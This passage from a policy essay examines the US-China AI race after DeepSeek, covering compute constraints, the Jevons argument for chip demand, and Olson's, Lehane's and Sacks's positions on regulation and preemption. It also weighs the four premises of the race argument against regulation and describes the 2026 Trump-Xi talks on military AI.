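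Companies that own computing capacity are in a stronger position. Krywko (2026) writes in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. DeepSeek acknowledged in April that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Publishing the weights partly solves the problem, since other companies can then run the model in their own data centres, but those companies collect the fees. Groq and Fireworks already charge for this service, according to Shao and Graylin.

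This weakens the claim that money doesn't protect the US labs from competition. The billions that the chief executive boasted about at dinner can't stop a rival from training a good model, but they can buy the chips to serve a model to millions of people, which neither Chinese company could do when demand rose. This fits Olson's milder statement that investment was still necessary but no longer sufficient.

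### Whether cheaper AI means less spending

Investors sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 because they feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. The usual reply, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, is that greater efficiency can increase total use. Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made it worthwhile to use engines in more places.

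Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million and pays $1,000. A new method then cuts both the computing needed for each token and the price to a tenth. If the company now uses 500 million tokens, it pays $500 and needs half as many chips. If it hands whole jobs to AI agents and uses two billion, it pays $2,000 and needs twice as many chips as it did originally. Demand for chips rises only if use grows more than tenfold, so the argument that cheaper AI increases chip demand depends on how much more customers use when prices fall. The argument is also stronger for Nvidia than for OpenAI, because the extra tokens could all come from open models.

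Amodei gave a different reply in his January 2025 essay, arguing that AI companies spend their savings from efficiency on training more capable models because better models are so valuable. If every lab can use the same methods, the one with the most computing power still ends up with the best model. That would explain why American labs kept their lead after DeepSeek published its techniques.

American companies have not cut their spending. Shao and Graylin expect the capital spending of the largest US technology companies to reach $1 trillion in 2026, based on company filings. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, according to Dubach, compared with $6.6 billion in the earlier round that Olson called the largest in venture capital history. Investors and executives clearly rejected the idea that the spending was a waste, though it may still not pay off. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*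 (Liu, 2026) reported that K3's release revived the same doubts, although analysts still expected demand for computing to rise.

Olson still has her doubts, but for a different reason. In a November column, *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, Olson (2026) says little about cheap rivals and asks whether enough people want what the data centres will produce. She writes that the use of AI agents would have to grow by 2,000% to 3,000% to justify the investment. Agents ordered only 504 of the 320 million trips and deliveries that Uber processed in the week of Halloween. The research firm Gartner found that fewer than 10% of businesses' agent deployments were producing a robust return. Olson advises the industry to show customers which real problems its products can solve, which is almost the same advice she gave in January 2025.

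The column directly challenges the Jevons argument, which depends on that growth in use. Her Uber figures are good evidence about consumers, but businesses' AI bills have grown enough to alarm their finance departments. Wright reports that the consulting firm Accenture, which had pressed senior staff to use AI, later told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude. An employer that sets such a limit has found plenty of uses for AI but objects to the price, so it has good reason to try a cheaper model.

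## The race with China as an argument against regulation

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as one of many people who made the race argument, that the United States should not regulate its AI companies because regulation would let China take the lead. Olson addressed two versions of this argument that February, one from Google and one from the US government.

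### Olson's replies to Google and to Vance

Hassabis had defended dropping Google's weapons pledge partly by citing an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. Olson agreed that the world had become more complex but denied that this was a reason to give up a code of ethics for war. She found the argument especially troubling from Hassabis, who had pledged in 2018, along with more than 2,400 people in AI, not to work on autonomous weapons.

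Olson attributed Google's reversal to years of pressure to win military contracts, an "ultra-hot market" and an administration that companies are afraid to refuse. A voluntary promise lasts only until the pressure gets strong enough, so she wanted binding rules, including human oversight of all military AI. She also backed a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, for national authorities to treat military AI like nuclear facilities and demand clear evidence of its safety margins. She hoped governments would act before "race dynamics" made such rules harder to set up.

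International rules would also address Hassabis's worry better than a company's pledge. If Google alone turns down military work, a competitor takes the contract and China's army is unaffected. The enforcement body Olson proposed could restrain both the competitor and China's army, if China joined.

At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". Olson replied that the summit statement was hardly excessive, since it set only hazy goals such as making AI "trustworthy". She added that American companies already dominated the industry. Nvidia had an effective monopoly on AI chips, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft controlled much of the cloud and most of the popular models. She wrote that the next summit needed to establish more concrete oversight.

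Olson's point about dominance works against Vance's picture of an infant industry, but less well against the fear of China, because a leading company can still lose its lead. She had said roughly the same about the American labs two weeks earlier. She was also guessing at motives when she attributed the American refusal to sign to "increasing paranoia about China". Britain refused too, complaining that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance, which Olson thought was a more sensible reason.

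### The charge against the companies

The "paranoia" remark is about the government. In her columns on DeepSeek, Google and Paris, Olson does not accuse AI companies of using China to escape regulation, though other writers have done so for years.

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described how the race with China is used as an argument against regulation. Its best evidence is a photograph of the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a congressional hearing in 2018, which advised him to answer any question about breaking up Facebook by saying that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former defence officials warned that antitrust bills would endanger national security. Politico then found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

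Transformer covers this argument up to 2026. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Another Bloomberg Opinion column, published in BusinessWorld in December 2025 as *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, calls China a "useful bogeyman". The White House cited Chinese competition as a reason to override state AI laws in the same week that it allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips. The chip decision would be hard to explain if China's progress were the main concern.

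None of this proves the race argument wrong, since a company can profit from a true claim. Transformer accepts that some of the people making the argument are sincere.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence of competition with China in its 13 March 2025 proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that R1 was noteworthy as a "gauge" of that competition and not for its abilities, which were "at best on par with several US models". He concluded that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

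He also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and warned that Chinese law could force it to hand over users' data. He offered no evidence of a subsidy, and High-Flyer had paid for DeepSeek's early work. The warning about data makes sense for DeepSeek's own app, but a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't need to send DeepSeek any data.

Lehane's first request was for federal preemption, which overrides or blocks state laws. He counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures and argued that they would benefit China because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wanted a federal partnership that companies could join on a "purely voluntary" basis. By joining, OpenAI or any other company would be shielded from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. He gave SB 1047 as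 an example of such rules.

The 781 bills were only proposals, so they can't explain why the American lead had narrowed. Lehane's worry about enforcement is more reasonable, because a state can fine a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou.

Lehane also asked the government to protect American companies' ability to train on copyrighted work under fair use. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument is stronger than the one about state laws, because training data directly affects how good a model is. But it would also justify taking almost any input without paying its owners, as long as Chinese companies did the same.

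### Where preemption stands

Congress has not passed the federal preemption of state AI laws that OpenAI wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a measure blocking state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. David Sacks then promoted "One Rulebook for AI", arguing that a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation and let China "race ahead". Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but Lehane concedes in a footnote to his submission that preemption requires an act of Congress.

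Sacks has a point about the patchwork of state laws, and even the Bloomberg column that attacks him says it makes building AI slower and more complicated. But many of these laws have little to do with China. Some protect children from harmful chatbots, and others deal with discrimination by software that screens job applicants. Laws aimed at the most powerful models are rarer. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) counts three states, California, Illinois and New York, that require top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

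In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in the House that would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard is now possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

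### The race argument in four premises

The argument against regulation depends on four claims:

1. The US and China are in a single contest, and the winner gains a lasting advantage.
2. Regulation would slow American labs enough to matter.
3. China would not slow down as well.
4. Losing to China would be worse than the harms that regulation prevents.

In its strongest form, the argument is that the American lead is a matter of months, so even modest delays could use it up. Vance's fear of smothering a new industry and Sacks's complaint about one-sided rules are both part of this argument. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other country set the global standard. On this view, a safety law that handed the lead to China would defeat its own purpose,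 because a government less interested in safety would control the most powerful systems.

#### One contest with a lasting prize

People who believe in the race disagree about what it means to win. Some of Biden's officials thought the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance. Sacks says that the US wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack". That kind of win is never final, because customers can later leave American models, as DoorDash did when it moved between American and Chinese ones.

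Transformer also doubts that China's government is trying to reach general intelligence first. The country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build general intelligence would require.

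However, companies can race without a government plan. Liang founded DeepSeek to build general intelligence, and *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) describes leading Chinese AI companies as determined to overtake the US while Silicon Valley worries about losing control. It has also become more plausible since Olson wrote that winning the race would bring a lasting advantage, because labs now use AI to speed up their own research, which could turn a small lead into a large one. At present that would help the American labs, which are ahead.

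Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The comparison captures the surprise but is a poor argument for deregulation. The US responded to Sputnik by creating NASA and spending public money on science education. The Soviet Union also kept its rocket designs secret, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its methods. Olson was sure that engineers in Silicon Valley were already copying those methods.

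#### How much rules would slow American labs

Regulations differ in how much they burden AI companies. Publishing a description of safety tests takes some staff time. A ban on training with copyrighted text could make a model worse. Olson's proposal, compulsory tests before release, falls between these two.

Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and the tests delay every release by one month. If a lab can work on its next model during the tests, the lead falls to seven months and stays there. If the lab has to wait for the results before starting the next model, and releases three models a year, it loses three months every year and the lead is gone in less than three years. A regulator can largely avoid these repeated delays by restricting releases but not research.

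Even the one-month loss may be an overestimate. If Chinese labs learn from the outputs of American models, as the US government alleges, they can't start until those models are available, so delaying the American release would delay the copy too.

#### Whether China would slow down

China also regulates its technology companies. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, describes an extensive Chinese system of AI rules, assessments, filings, technical standards and government oversight. The AI Now Institute earlier pointed to China's data protection laws and its antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, the sort of action that Facebook's executives said would give China an advantage.

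These examples refute the claim that Chinese companies can do whatever they want, but they don't show that the rules hold back China's most advanced models. A country can police what chatbots tell the public and still push its labs to build better ones as fast as they can. The examples also don't show that China would slow down if the United States did. Lin reports that people in China see the fear of losing control of AI as an American problem, and that Chinese developers dismiss American warnings as hypocrisy.

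This is probably the strongest of the four premises when the US is deciding on a law by itself. It has much less force against Olson's international rules, which would apply to both countries. Checking that each side complies with those rules would be difficult, because software is easier to hide than a missile.

#### Comparing a lost lead with the harms

A safety rule can be worth having even if losing to China would be worse than any accident. A rule changes the chance of each outcome, usually by a small amount. Suppose losing would be ten times as bad as a serious AI accident. A rule that raises the chance of losing by half a percentage point is worth having if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than five points. A rule that has no effect on the race is worth having if it prevents any harm and costs little.

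Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but the sum shows why the argument has to be judged separately for each rule. It is a serious objection to a rule that would halt development for a year, but a weak one to a disclosure law or a rule on chatbots for children. Vance and Lehane both made the argument in general terms, and the statement Vance objected to in Paris imposed almost no burden.

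### The same fear, used for other policies

People who agree that China is a threat have drawn very different conclusions from that, as the examples below from Transformer, BusinessWorld, Lehane's submission and Carr show.

| Who | What they want |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption of state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, more data centres |
| David Sacks | A single federal rulebook, with Chinese AI running on American chips |
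| Nvidia | Looser export controls, so that the world uses American technology |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter export controls and, since 2026, a slower pace of development |

Amodei and Nvidia both cite the US rivalry with China but want opposite policies on chip exports. Amodei has warned that China could surpass the US economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, so he wants to deny it the chips. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Each position also suits the company's business, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

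In his 2026 essay *We must pace the frontier*, Amodei called on governments to slow the development of increasingly powerful models. In Carr's summary of the plan, independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, regulation would follow, and democratic governments would then coordinate with one another. Global agreements with China on testing, dangerous uses and the pace of development would come last. Carr objects that this treats China as the difficult last participant in a system the US and its allies must build first, when China already has its own rules.

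Chip controls and safety rules can support each other. If controls lengthen the American lead, the US can use some of that lead for testing without falling behind. Someone who fears China could therefore want more regulation at home without contradiction, as long as the controls work.

### What DeepSeek changes

DeepSeek's success weakens the race argument in one respect. If a competitor can reproduce a leading model within months, being first is less valuable, and a government loses less by accepting a short delay from regulation.

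Downloadable Chinese models create a problem for Olson's proposal to test models before companies release them to the public. If a tested American model refuses to help a criminal, they can download a Chinese one and retrain it to remove the refusals. Lehane claimed that DeepSeek's models were already more willing to explain identity fraud and other crimes. A strict American law could also push honest customers towards less tested models.

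American law can still reach much of this use. It could set conditions for any company that offers a model to US customers, wherever the model was made, including companies that host Chinese models for a fee. It has little control over someone who runs a copy privately.

Regulating American labs also still has some value because the most capable models, and so the most dangerous abilities, still tend to appear there first. If a safety test shows that a new model can break into common software, the software's makers can work on a fix before a comparable open model appears. An eight-month lead gives them useful time, but a lead of a few weeks would help very little, and governments would then have to rely on better defences or on an agreement with China.

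### Talks between the two governments

By autumn 2026 the two governments were discussing a limited agreement of this kind. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

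Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Olson had asked in 2025 for such tests to be compulsory, but exchanging methods would not require anyone to run them.

The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting was closer to her column on Google. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition", though he also insisted that American labs must keep their lead. The administration had used the race with China to argue against regulation, but it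 had thus accepted that rivals can share a limit on the most dangerous uses.

The agreement is much weaker than what Olson proposed. Bessent spoke of "major" military operations, which could exclude a single drone choosing a single target, and he described no inspections or penalties. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's appeal doesn't prove that China would accept binding limits, and Trump's refusal means nobody has yet tested whether it would.
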